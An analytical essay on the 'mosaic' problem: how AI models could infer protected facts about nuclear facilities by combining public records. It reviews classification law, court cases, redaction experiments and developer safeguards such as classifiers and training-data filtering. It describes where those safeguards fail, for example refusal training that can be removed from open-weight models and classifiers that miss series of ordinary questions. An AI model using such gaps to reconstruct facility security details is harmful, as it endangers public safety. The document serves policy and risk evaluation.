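The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), still in force, governs most American secrets. It lets an official classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items do not, and that connection itself qualifies for classification. The government must own, produce or control the information, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include government programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities. An official who significantly doubts the need to classify information must leave it unclassified.

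The previous order had the same wording on collections. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to collections under that order.

Nuclear information also has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Energy Department applies it through *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), usually cited as 10 CFR Part 1045. This rule covers Restricted Data, which is data on designing nuclear weapons, making material for them and using that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. Subpart D distinguishes two ways that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined.

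In *association*, two or more different facts make a classified statement when combined in a specific way. For example, if it is public that a brewery buys all the grain for its new beer from one farm, and that the farm grows only rye, anyone who combines these facts learns the main ingredient of the secret recipe. In *compilation*, many similar items gain value through their selection, arrangement or completeness. A full year of delivery notes shows how much beer the brewery makes, which a single note does not.

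An official trained as a classifier may decide without further approval whether an association is classified, and must then mark each of the associated passages if the document is marked passage by passage. To decide on a compilation, the classifier needs an official guide that covers the topic. Without one, the decision generally goes to the director of the department's Office of Classification. Officials never mark the individual parts of a classified compilation, because no part is secret on its own. To let the public see as much as possible, they are supposed to move the secret material into a separate addendum and release the rest.

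These powers barely apply to the records that worried the experts who met in 2025. Part 1045 presumes that information about civilian power reactors and most of the fuel cycle is unclassified. The exception is uranium enrichment, where a compilation could well be classified. The NRC can withhold a power station's security plan as Safeguards Information, a separate category of unclassified information. Neither classification nor Safeguards Information protects the station's ordinary licensing papers, however much they reveal together.

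The American rules are also hard to apply to a private person who uses an AI model to assemble a mosaic from public information. The executive order does not cover information that the government neither produced nor controls. The Energy Department can classify privately generated nuclear data, but only the secretary or deputy secretary may make that decision, and the department must then announce it in the *Federal Register*.

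British law depends less on classification labels. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, it is a crime to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. The maximum sentence is seven years. The information need not be classified, so on its wording the offence could cover a collection of individually harmless items. Separate regulations from 2003 require companies in the civil nuclear industry to protect sensitive nuclear information. These rules can deter a researcher or journalist who has a career to lose, but they will not deter someone already planning a theft.

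### Can a collection be secret when its parts are not?

Arvin Quist, an American classification specialist, thought that officials should not classify a plain compilation. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which closely follows an article Quist published in 1992, points out that an adversary who can get the parts can make the same compilation. Classifying it therefore costs money, protects nothing and makes the classification system less credible.

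Quist builds on the keystone principle, an Energy Department rule that nobody may divide a secret so finely that every piece is unclassified. If every piece is public and the whole is still supposed to be secret, someone misjudged a piece. The principle was already old in 1992. In 1956 a Defense Department committee of a former assistant secretary and four retired senior officers cited the classification of compilations of unclassified information as an attempt "to do the impossible". In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission told its staff that such compilations are unclassified.

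Quist makes an exception for compilations to which an expert has added something, such as a judgement about which of several published figures is reliable. The judgement is new information, which officials can assess like any other. The NRC's guidance allows similar exceptions. The fact that a collection is complete may be classified, and so may the fact that it is an official evaluation.

Completeness is an awkward criterion, as a puzzle that Quist borrows from another classifier shows. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, any cutoff in between is arbitrary. The puzzle also counts against one of Quist's own arguments, that because unclassified items each do zero damage, any number of them do zero damage. Items that are harmless separately can do damage together. In the night-shift example, three clues that each left the answer in doubt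 together made the shift three times as likely to exist as not. The practical argument, that the government cannot stop others from making the collection, is much better.

Withholding a compilation gives more protection when recreating it would take more labour. Quist considered a rule that would protect any compilation that took substantial effort to make, and mentioned a Manhattan Project guideline under which officials weighing declassification counted 15 person-years of work as substantial. Quist rejected the rule for compilations that need no expertise, but the effort of recreating them did give some protection. A person who reads 200 pages on each of 230 working days a year gets through 690,000 pages in 15 years, little more than 1% of the NRC's archive. A model can read that much at a small fraction of the cost, so keeping an official's compilation secret delays others much less than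 it did in 1992.

As AI models improve, officials have more reason to withhold individual documents and less reason to classify collections of them. Quist says that before releasing any item, a classifier should assume that the reader is highly qualified and has already read everything related that is public. Few people fitted that description, but frontier models come much closer, so an official who took the assumption seriously would release fewer documents. Withholding individual documents deprives the public of more information than classifying collections does.

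### The mosaic argument in court

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from US federal agencies, but an agency can refuse under several exemptions. Exemption 1, described in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, covers records properly classified under an executive order. When an agency says a harmless-looking record is secret because of what it would reveal alongside others, a judge has to decide whether to believe the agency.

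The mosaic comparison comes from *Halkin v. Helms*, a 1978 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington called intelligence work "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger spying. In another case that year, a requester asked for a list of the titles of National Security Council studies. The council refused to release even the unclassified titles, arguing that together they would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the president, and when. The judge agreed but left open a later request for the titles in scrambled order, a sensible distinction because much of the added information lay in the sequence.

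In 1982, the appeals court in Washington ruled on a reporter's request for the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. The Army's regulation had described the ratings of individual units as unclassified. A district judge had ordered the release of all the ratings, reasoning that different people could request them one at a time. The appeals court reversed that order, relying on sworn statements from Army generals. By then the Army had changed its regulation to classify the individual ratings too, as the keystone principle requires.

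A 1987 case produced a more useful test. The Defense Department had classified a set of bulletins that listed unclassified titles of research reports. The appeals court accepted that a compilation could be secret, but sent the case back to find out, among other things, whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available at public libraries. Withholding the official collection achieves little if the entries are already in libraries.

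The government has used the mosaic argument more often since the attacks of September 2001, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. In 2002 it used the argument in two appeals courts to justify closing the deportation hearings of people officials had linked to the investigation of the attacks. One court accepted the argument, and the other objected that the same reasoning could close any hearing. In 2003 the appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained after the attacks, reasoning that a full list could show terrorists how the investigation was going.

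David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the best-known criticism of the mosaic theory in 2005. He argued that mosaic claims are speculative and hard for a court to test, because the harm depends on other pieces that the judge cannot see and an adversary whom nobody can question. The same claim can be made about almost any record. In *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio interview from that time, the presenter summarised Pozen's view that the theory is by nature especially prone to abuse.

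The government replies that a judge sees one document while an intelligence agency sees thousands. An appeals court accepted this argument in 1972, in a dispute over a former CIA officer's writing, reasoning that an item that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with a broad view. An agency also can't prove its case in open court without revealing how the pieces fit together. And wrongly releasing a record, unlike wrongly withholding one, can't be corrected later.

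Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement about the world, and adds that governments usually offer it as an argument. Harmless items can obviously combine to reveal something sensitive, but whether a particular item would do so is a factual question that American courts have been poor at asking. Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, found that courts upheld Exemption 1 claims despite substandard government submissions 76.2% of the time, and that the quality of a submission had no statistically significant effect on the result. Perlin proposes that agencies report a probability when they claim that disclosure would do harm, which would at least expose claims that rest on a remote possibility.

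The FBI once ran an exercise called "Operation Mosaic" that was something like a test of mosaic theory. Judge Williams of the D.C. Circuit recounts that the bureau's director described it in a 1982 article on the theory. Someone later filed a Freedom of Information Act request asking how the FBI understood and used the theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FBI had not adequately explained its handling of that request.

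### The regulator's library in 2004

The NRC has to make this choice about its own archive, and has twice suddenly cut off public access. In October 2001 it took its entire website offline and restored it gradually. On 25 October 2004, after press reports that sensitive material was available in its online document library, it suspended public access to the library while staff reviewed the contents. It restored access in stages, and later issued guidance on which unclassified but security-related information licensees should mark so that the agency could withhold it.

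The suspension was a reasonable emergency measure. An agency that suspects a mistake somewhere in a huge collection needs time to find it, and closing the collection limits new copies in the meantime. But everyone who used the library lost access, including people preparing objections to licences, and the suspension did nothing about copies that people had already made.

A narrower policy from the same year did more visible harm. In 2004 the NRC and the office that runs the US Navy's reactor programme began withholding practically all documents about a Tennessee plant that makes navy fuel. In March 2006 highly enriched uranium solution spilled there, which the NRC classed as an "abnormal occurrence", its term for a significant incident. The public learned of the spill only in 2007, through a report to Congress, so residents could not have asked for a hearing about it before then. After members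 of Congress protested, the NRC reviewed its policy and released many of the documents. One case doesn't establish how much harm secrecy does on average, but this one shows how a blanket rule meant to prevent theft can hide a safety failure.

Part 1045 guards against this by barring officials from using classification to withhold information that bears *solely* on the environment or on public or worker health and safety. The word "solely" limits this safeguard, because a document that explains how a safety system could fail also bears on security. The safeguard also applies only to classification, and most of the Tennessee documents were unclassified papers that officials had restricted under a different label.

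### Deleting a sentence to protect a secret

A reviewer who wants to release a document without completing a mosaic has to know which sentence would complete it. In *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, Rollings and Oard (2025) tested how well current methods find such sentences. They used 4,000 general-knowledge questions whose answers require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs, and treated each answer as a secret. Each question came with ten paragraphs. They treated nine as already public, including one of the two needed for the answer, and the tenth, the other needed paragraph, as a document awaiting release.

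The researchers ran each system on all ten paragraphs and recorded whether it inferred the secret. They then blacked out the sentences of the unreleased paragraph one at a time and checked whether any single deletion made the system fail.

| System | Secrets it answered | Answers that one deletion could stop | Answers that no single deletion could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever, built for such questions | 2,722 | 639 | 2,083 |
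| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 990 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 1,032 | 903 |
| An older, simpler neural network | 1,697 | 261 | 1,436 |

Against the strongest system, the best possible deletion protected fewer than one in four of the exposed secrets. In the other cases, the system may have known the answer from its training, found it in another sentence of the same paragraph, or worked it out from the nine public paragraphs alone. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Knowledge from training is probably a more common cause here than it would be for a protected nuclear fact, because the language models had learned from Wikipedia, while nobody has published the protected fact.

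A model that can infer a secret can't necessarily identify the words that gave it away. Beam Retriever picked an effective deletion in 602 of the 639 cases where one existed, or 94%. GPT-4o and Llama 3 each did so in 54% of their cases when asked for one sentence, which Rollings and Oard judge no better than random choice. Those two models had to name a sentence that helped explain their answer. In Al Ameen's experiment with invented firms, the passages that models quoted also often had little to do with their answers. These are old models, and current ones may well choose better.

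A government reviewer also does not know what software an adversary will use. When Rollings and Oard deleted sentences chosen by one system and then tested another, much of the protection disappeared. Of the other systems used to choose deletions against Beam Retriever, GPT-4o did best, but its choices stopped only 285 of Beam Retriever's answers, less than half of the 639 possible. A simple rule of deleting sentences that contain the secret answer stopped about a third. That rule resembles ordinary redaction, and it misses sentences that only point towards the answer.

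A second experiment used a network of linked facts, mostly about films and people, with 150 links chosen as secrets. For 21 of these, every system could infer the secret from the public facts alone, so withholding anything more was useless. For 46, no system could infer the secret even with everything released, so withholding was unnecessary. For 35, no single deletion was enough. Removing one fact made a difference for the remaining 48, about a third. When the researchers chose secrets that clustered around the same people or things, that number rose to 72. Secrets about a nuclear site probably cluster too, which is mildly encouraging for reviewers.

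Trying every deletion is feasible for a paragraph of about four sentences, but not for an archive. Checking a new document against each of the NRC's 3 million existing ones would take 3 million comparisons, and checking it against every pair of them would take about 4.5 trillion. Human reviewers cannot do this, and Rollings and Oard note that the cost of mosaic review already leaves large quantities of harmless material unreviewed and therefore unreleased. Imperfect software could help clear that backlog, as long as officials do not treat a clean result as proof that a document is safe to release. Rollings and Oard warn that their results guarantee nothing about models they did not test.

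### Why released records stay released

Rollings and Oard illustrate the mosaic problem with a 1987 message to Colin Powell that the US government released twice, with different passages blacked out each time. One version mentions a discussion of Egypt's military debt. The other includes a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. A reader who combined both versions with an old newspaper report about a nuclear-powered ship in the Suez Canal could infer that Washington was discussing debt relief to win passage for such ships. Each reviewer's choice may have been defensible, but the second reviewer could not withdraw what the first had already released.

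Under the executive order on classification, officials may reclassify information that the government has properly declassified and released only if the head of the agency approves it in writing, document by document, and only if they can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Officials may be able to meet these conditions for a paper file that only a few historians have consulted. The conditions are almost impossible to meet for a document that has been on the web, because search engines, libraries and private collectors may hold copies. A language model may also have been trained on the document, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

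A 2006 government audit found that agencies had withdrawn more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the US National Archives since 1995, and that about a quarter of the withdrawals it sampled were clearly inappropriate. Historians already had copies of some of the records. Withdrawal can also draw attention to a document, since anyone with an older copy of the collection can see what is missing.

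Officials can't take back a published fact, but they can refuse to confirm it. The Energy Department has a "no comment" policy for classified nuclear information that appears in published sources. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department's notice introducing the current rule, refers to the damage a comment could do to national security. Under this policy, officials don't help readers check what they have inferred about a protected site. This protection remains after the documents are released, even if readers get better at analyzing them.

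### Publishing less, or publishing for machines

The two bodies that organised the 2025 meetings have both cautiously raised the question of how much to publish. Case Lackner and Kara say only that states may need to discuss it, and do not call for withdrawing records. They also note that a model may learn about one facility from information on others of the same design, so a country may gain little by withholding its records if another country publishes its own.

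Suppose that in the brewery example the job advertisement and the bus timetable are already public, and the town council is deciding whether to release the neighbour's letter about noise. With two independent clues, an outsider puts the chance of a night shift at 50%. With the letter, it rises to 75%. Withholding the letter therefore has some value, provided that the letter adds independent evidence and that no copy exists elsewhere. But withholding it also prevents other neighbours from learning that someone has complained about the noise, because the council can't show them the letter without also showing it to the thief.

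Officials are likely to overestimate the benefit of withholding records. If a released document contributes to an attack, someone will ask who approved its release, but hardly anyone hears about a harmless document that was withheld. Nobody knows how often officials classify by compilation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) reports that the US government last counted its classification decisions for the 2017 fiscal year, when there were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million that applied earlier ones to new documents. The institute wants financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually classify too much, and rewards for staff who successfully challenge a classification.

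The effect of withholding records on public trust is harder to measure. People who live near a reactor have little reason to believe it is safe if only the operator and the regulator can check. A reactor accident that outside scrutiny would have prevented could do as much harm as the sabotage that secrecy is meant to stop. No one has published an estimate of how likely either event is, so any claim that one risk outweighs the other is a guess.

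The evidence supports some kinds of withholding better than others. Withholding new, site-specific security details does little harm because safety reviewers outside the government seldom need them, and it can work because no copies exist yet. Replacing a precise statement with a vaguer one often preserves what the public needs from a document. Withdrawing decades of licensing records would do a lot of harm and protect little, since copies would survive and mainly people who obey the rules would lose access.

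Governments are making scientific records easier for machines to read. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes an office that publishes the unclassified results of research the department funds and provides software interfaces for AI and large-scale analysis. The office consults the department's lawyers and programme staff to make sure releases disclose nothing unintended. The plan does not mention checking what a release reveals when combined with earlier ones.

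These are research results, most of which have little to do with the security of any site, and AI that reads them could speed up work on energy and medicine. The NRC's planned full-text interface to its own archive is a harder case, because it would simplify searching a collection that includes licensing records for working reactors. An agency could keep every document open to individual readers and still ask those who want millions of pages at once to register. That would keep some of the difficulty that used to protect the archive without affecting a neighbour's access. Registration would not stop someone who already has a copy or who collects the pages slowly.

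## What AI developers can block, and how the risk could be tested

Governments cannot take back the records they have released, so any further protection has to come from the facilities or the AI companies whose models read the records. These companies have four main safeguards.

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer gives a model harmful requests late in its training and rewards it for declining them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that safety behaviour learned at this stage can be fragile. Developers therefore add *classifiers*, separate AI systems that label conversations as harmful or harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs some classifiers in real time to block harmful exchanges, and more powerful ones afterwards to find attempts to defeat its safeguards. It exempts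 some users from the blocking.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across conversations, and data filtering removes documents from the training text before a model can learn from them.

### A classifier for weapons questions

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give out dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

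After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation is about developing weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. To check the classifier without using customers' conversations, the company generated more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA confirmed that the classifier had labelled them correctly.

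Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. For all three figures to be correct, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. With 300 prompts, the classifier would have missed about 11 harmful ones and correctly passed about 80 harmless ones. Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a 1 in 11 chance of flagging none of the 80.

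Harmful conversations are also much rarer in real use than in the test, which causes the same problem as searching satellite images for secret enrichment plants. If one in 1,000 nuclear conversations is about building a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, more than nine in ten flags would be false.

Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. During a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. The company concluded that the classifier works well in practice but gave no accuracy figures for real conversations.

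Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, dismissed the project as security theatre. Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This doubt is reasonable for weapons secrets, but it does not settle whether a model could infer protected facts about facilities, because the mosaic effect needs only public documents.

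The partnership's future became uncertain in early 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The department does not appear to have published the outcome.

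Anthropic and the NNSA designed the classifier to let discussions of nuclear energy through, so it would normally allow questions about a power station's licensing papers. Anthropic's later policies do not appear to fill this gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has sections on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the model's ability to act on its own, but its contents list has no heading for nuclear weapons or facilities. The nearest safeguard blocks people from using the model to hack into critical infrastructure, which is different from working out facts from a site's public records. Anthropic may test for nuclear risks without publishing the results, as it did in 2024. No other developer appears to have announced that it screens for facility information.

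### Screening for inference

Weapons development is a distinct subject, so a conversation about it is evidence of what the person wants. Questions about a facility's public records are much weaker evidence, because engineers, inspectors and journalists ask them too.

A list of warning signs would also be much harder to write for facilities than for weapons. One agency could describe suspicious weapons questions in general terms without giving away any secrets. The facts that matter about facilities differ from site to site, and a classifier would have to contain a protected fact to recognise it in a model's output. Regulators in dozens of countries would therefore have to give their secrets to AI companies, most of them foreign. Case Lackner and Kara accept that the variety of facilities and the secrecy around them make it unrealistic to block every route to misuse.

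Looking at conversations together could help in principle. But Anthropic's summarising tool starts from conversations that a classifier has already flagged, and the classifier may not flag any conversations in a series of ordinary questions.

Developers have a better chance of blocking these inferences if they screen by type of answer. A model could decline to reconstruct the blacked-out passages of a security document, or to estimate how a named site is guarded, without the developer knowing the truth about the site. The refusal would not confirm anything either, since the model would decline whether its estimate was right or wrong. Case Lackner and Kara recommend a similar approach to developers for sensitive subjects such as a facility's layout or the failures that could make it vulnerable.

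Such a rule would obstruct some legitimate work, because how a reactor could fail is a central subject of every safety review. Anthropic faces the same problem in cybersecurity, where it admits that its classifiers block some harmless uses as a precaution. It responds by vetting users. Only approved people and organisations can directly use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. A nuclear regulator or plant operator could easily pass a similar check. Someone who lives near a reactor and is preparing an objection to its licence probably could not, although public records exist partly for such people.

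The Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting the information that models can collect and process. Developers could remove some information from models or use classifiers that flag keywords, and the nuclear industry could publish fewer sensitive details. But the Forum is unsure which measures are needed and which industry should take them.

### Removing documents from the training data

The best evidence on filtering comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from acquiring knowledge related to biological weapons. They flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. For some models they discarded all the flagged documents, which made up more than 8% of the main training text. For others they used a classifier in the final stage of training to restore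 harmless documents. It approved nearly half of the flagged documents, which suggests that a keyword filter might also flag many ordinary conversations.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without a list of answer options. On unrelated subjects, they did no worse than an unfiltered model. The researchers then trained the models on a large amount of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards had been added after training. The classifier and keyword search used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

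These models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the test covered one subject. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that the amount of retraining they tried was not very large in absolute terms. They think the greater obstacle to undoing the filtering may be obtaining good text on a dangerous subject.

Filtered models could still use information supplied with a question. In another test, the researchers gave the models 1,000 questions together with scientific abstracts that contained the answers, and the filtered models did well. A filtered model with web search can also read about a subject that its developer filtered out. In the brewery example, filtering prevents a model from recalling the night shift, but the model can still find the newspaper article or work out the answer from the bus timetable.

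O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little when harmful information is easy to search for, because a person could find it without the model. This argument is convincing when one page states the answer, but less convincing for the mosaic effect, where someone infers a sensitive fact by combining several sources.

Filtering training data for a derived fact would also remove little, because no document states the fact. A developer would have to leave out the harmless documents that point towards it, which could be most of a regulator's archive. The model would then give engineers worse answers about reactors, but could still read the archive online.

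The researchers in the study also tested *circuit breaking*, which changes a trained model so that it cannot process a chosen subject properly. These models struggled to answer even when the answer was in the text they were given, so the method could in principle hinder inference as well as recall. But a model that could not process licensing documents would be useless to a regulator. The researchers also trained models on false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would protect better than ignorance. This failed and often left the models knowing more about the real subject. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood every attack.

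### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers and account monitoring run on a company's own computers. When the company publishes a model's parameters, it loses both.

| Developer safeguard | On a company's service | On a downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works, with some failures | Users can remove it by further training |
| Classifiers | Block or flag conversations | Absent unless the user installs them |
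| Account monitoring | Can detect patterns and close accounts | Impossible |
| Data filtering | Limits recall | Limits recall, and is harder to undo |

Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard for an open-weight model but the least useful against inference from documents that the user supplies. The most important decision is whether to release the model at all, because the developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies.

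O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to be six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. This lag gives nuclear operators some warning. If tests show that a closed frontier model can infer protected facts, operators should assume that people will be able to run a model with the same ability on their own computers within a year or so. Even if a test finds no such ability, the next model may have it.

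### An invented facility with a known answer key

Both organizations behind the 2025 meetings want AI developers and nuclear specialists to assess the risk together. Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings where people could share sensitive information without being quoted. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers and specialists agree on the most plausible threats and design tests that use no sensitive or classified information.

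Researchers could test the risk with an invented facility. Nuclear engineers would design the site and list the facts its owner would protect. Other specialists would then write several decades of public records for it, such as licence applications, environmental studies and newspaper reports. Some records would be out of date, some would copy one another and a few would be wrong. The designers would record which documents support which answers, and would leave many protected facts with no support. No model could have learned the answers in training, so every correct answer would have to come from reading the records or guessing.

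The testers would then randomly assign volunteers to answer questions about the site with either a frontier model or only ordinary search software. The difference in performance between the groups would measure uplift. Both groups should include novices and experienced analysts, because AI may help them by very different amounts. The testers could also let an AI agent work alone.

Suppose that the volunteers face 100 questions, and the public record answers 30 of them. The average results might be as follows.

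| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 30 answerable questions | 9 | 24 |
| Lucky guesses on the other 70 | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 45 |
| Share of answers given that were right | 62% | 46% |

The model raises the number of correct answers from 16 to 38. Scoring leakage and guessing separately, as Al Ameen did with the invented firms, shows that 15 of the 22 additional correct answers come from better reading and 7 from luck. Fewer than half of the answers from volunteers with the model are right, and the volunteers cannot tell which ones. A thief choosing which answers to rely on might therefore be worse off than the totals suggest.

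To check further, the testers could make two versions of the facility that differ in one protected fact and in the documents that bear on it. A reader who follows the evidence will answer differently for each version, but one who repeats what is usual at such sites will not. The testers could also remove the documents that support an answer and see whether the answer changes, as Khan and colleagues did with people's posts.

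The testers would need several facilities with different designs and different amounts of published material, because the records of any single facility might be unusually revealing, however many volunteers took part. They should also test each model with and without its developer safeguards, since a refusal shows that the safeguards worked, but not whether the model could have answered. Anthropic already chooses between these two versions of its model on this basis for the tests in its system card.

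A trusted body, such as a national laboratory or a government AI institute, would keep the documents, the answer key and the detailed results, and publish only overall scores. The work on Anthropic's classifier is a partial precedent, because the NNSA and Anthropic agreed on test cases without the NNSA revealing its secrets or Anthropic sharing its users' conversations.

### Objections to the test

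The most serious objection is that invented records may be unrealistic. Their writers know the answers, so they could easily make the clues too neat or omit the tedious material that fills a real archive. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. For example, Al Ameen's analyser missed most of the facts in reworded articles.

Testing models on the records of a closed nuclear plant would be more realistic than testing them on invented sites, but it could expose working plants of the same design. A safer check would be to compare how well models do on a real business outside the nuclear industry, such as a brewery whose owners agreed to grade the answers, with how well they do on an invented one. If the scores were similar, results from the invented nuclear sites would be more believable.

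Operators could also test their own facilities, because they know the protected facts. They would need to run the model in a secure environment, as the NNSA did, and give it only public information. This would measure how much protected information the model can infer about a real site, which a test on an invented facility cannot do. The results would reveal the site's weaknesses, so the operator and regulator would have to keep them secret.

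The test itself could also help attackers. Instructions that get good answers about an invented site might work on a real one, and a ranking of the most revealing documents would show attackers where to look. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent and its instructions for a similar reason. The testers could publish the number of questions, the group sizes and the scores, but not the documents or the instructions.

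Secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the work, and a company or government might release only the results it liked. The public never learned what the NNSA found in 2024. The body running the test could reduce this problem by announcing beforehand which figures it will publish and when, and publishing them whatever they are. Independent reviewers with security clearance could examine the rest.

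A low score would not prove that a model lacks the ability. O'Brien and colleagues note that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, because someone else may find a better way of using it. A high score would be clearer evidence of ability, but it would not show that an attacker could act on the answers. The Frontier Model Forum thinks testing security at the facilities themselves may be more useful, but that measures something different. Testing models on the invented facility would give the people who design a site's defences a measured estimate of what an outsider might know.
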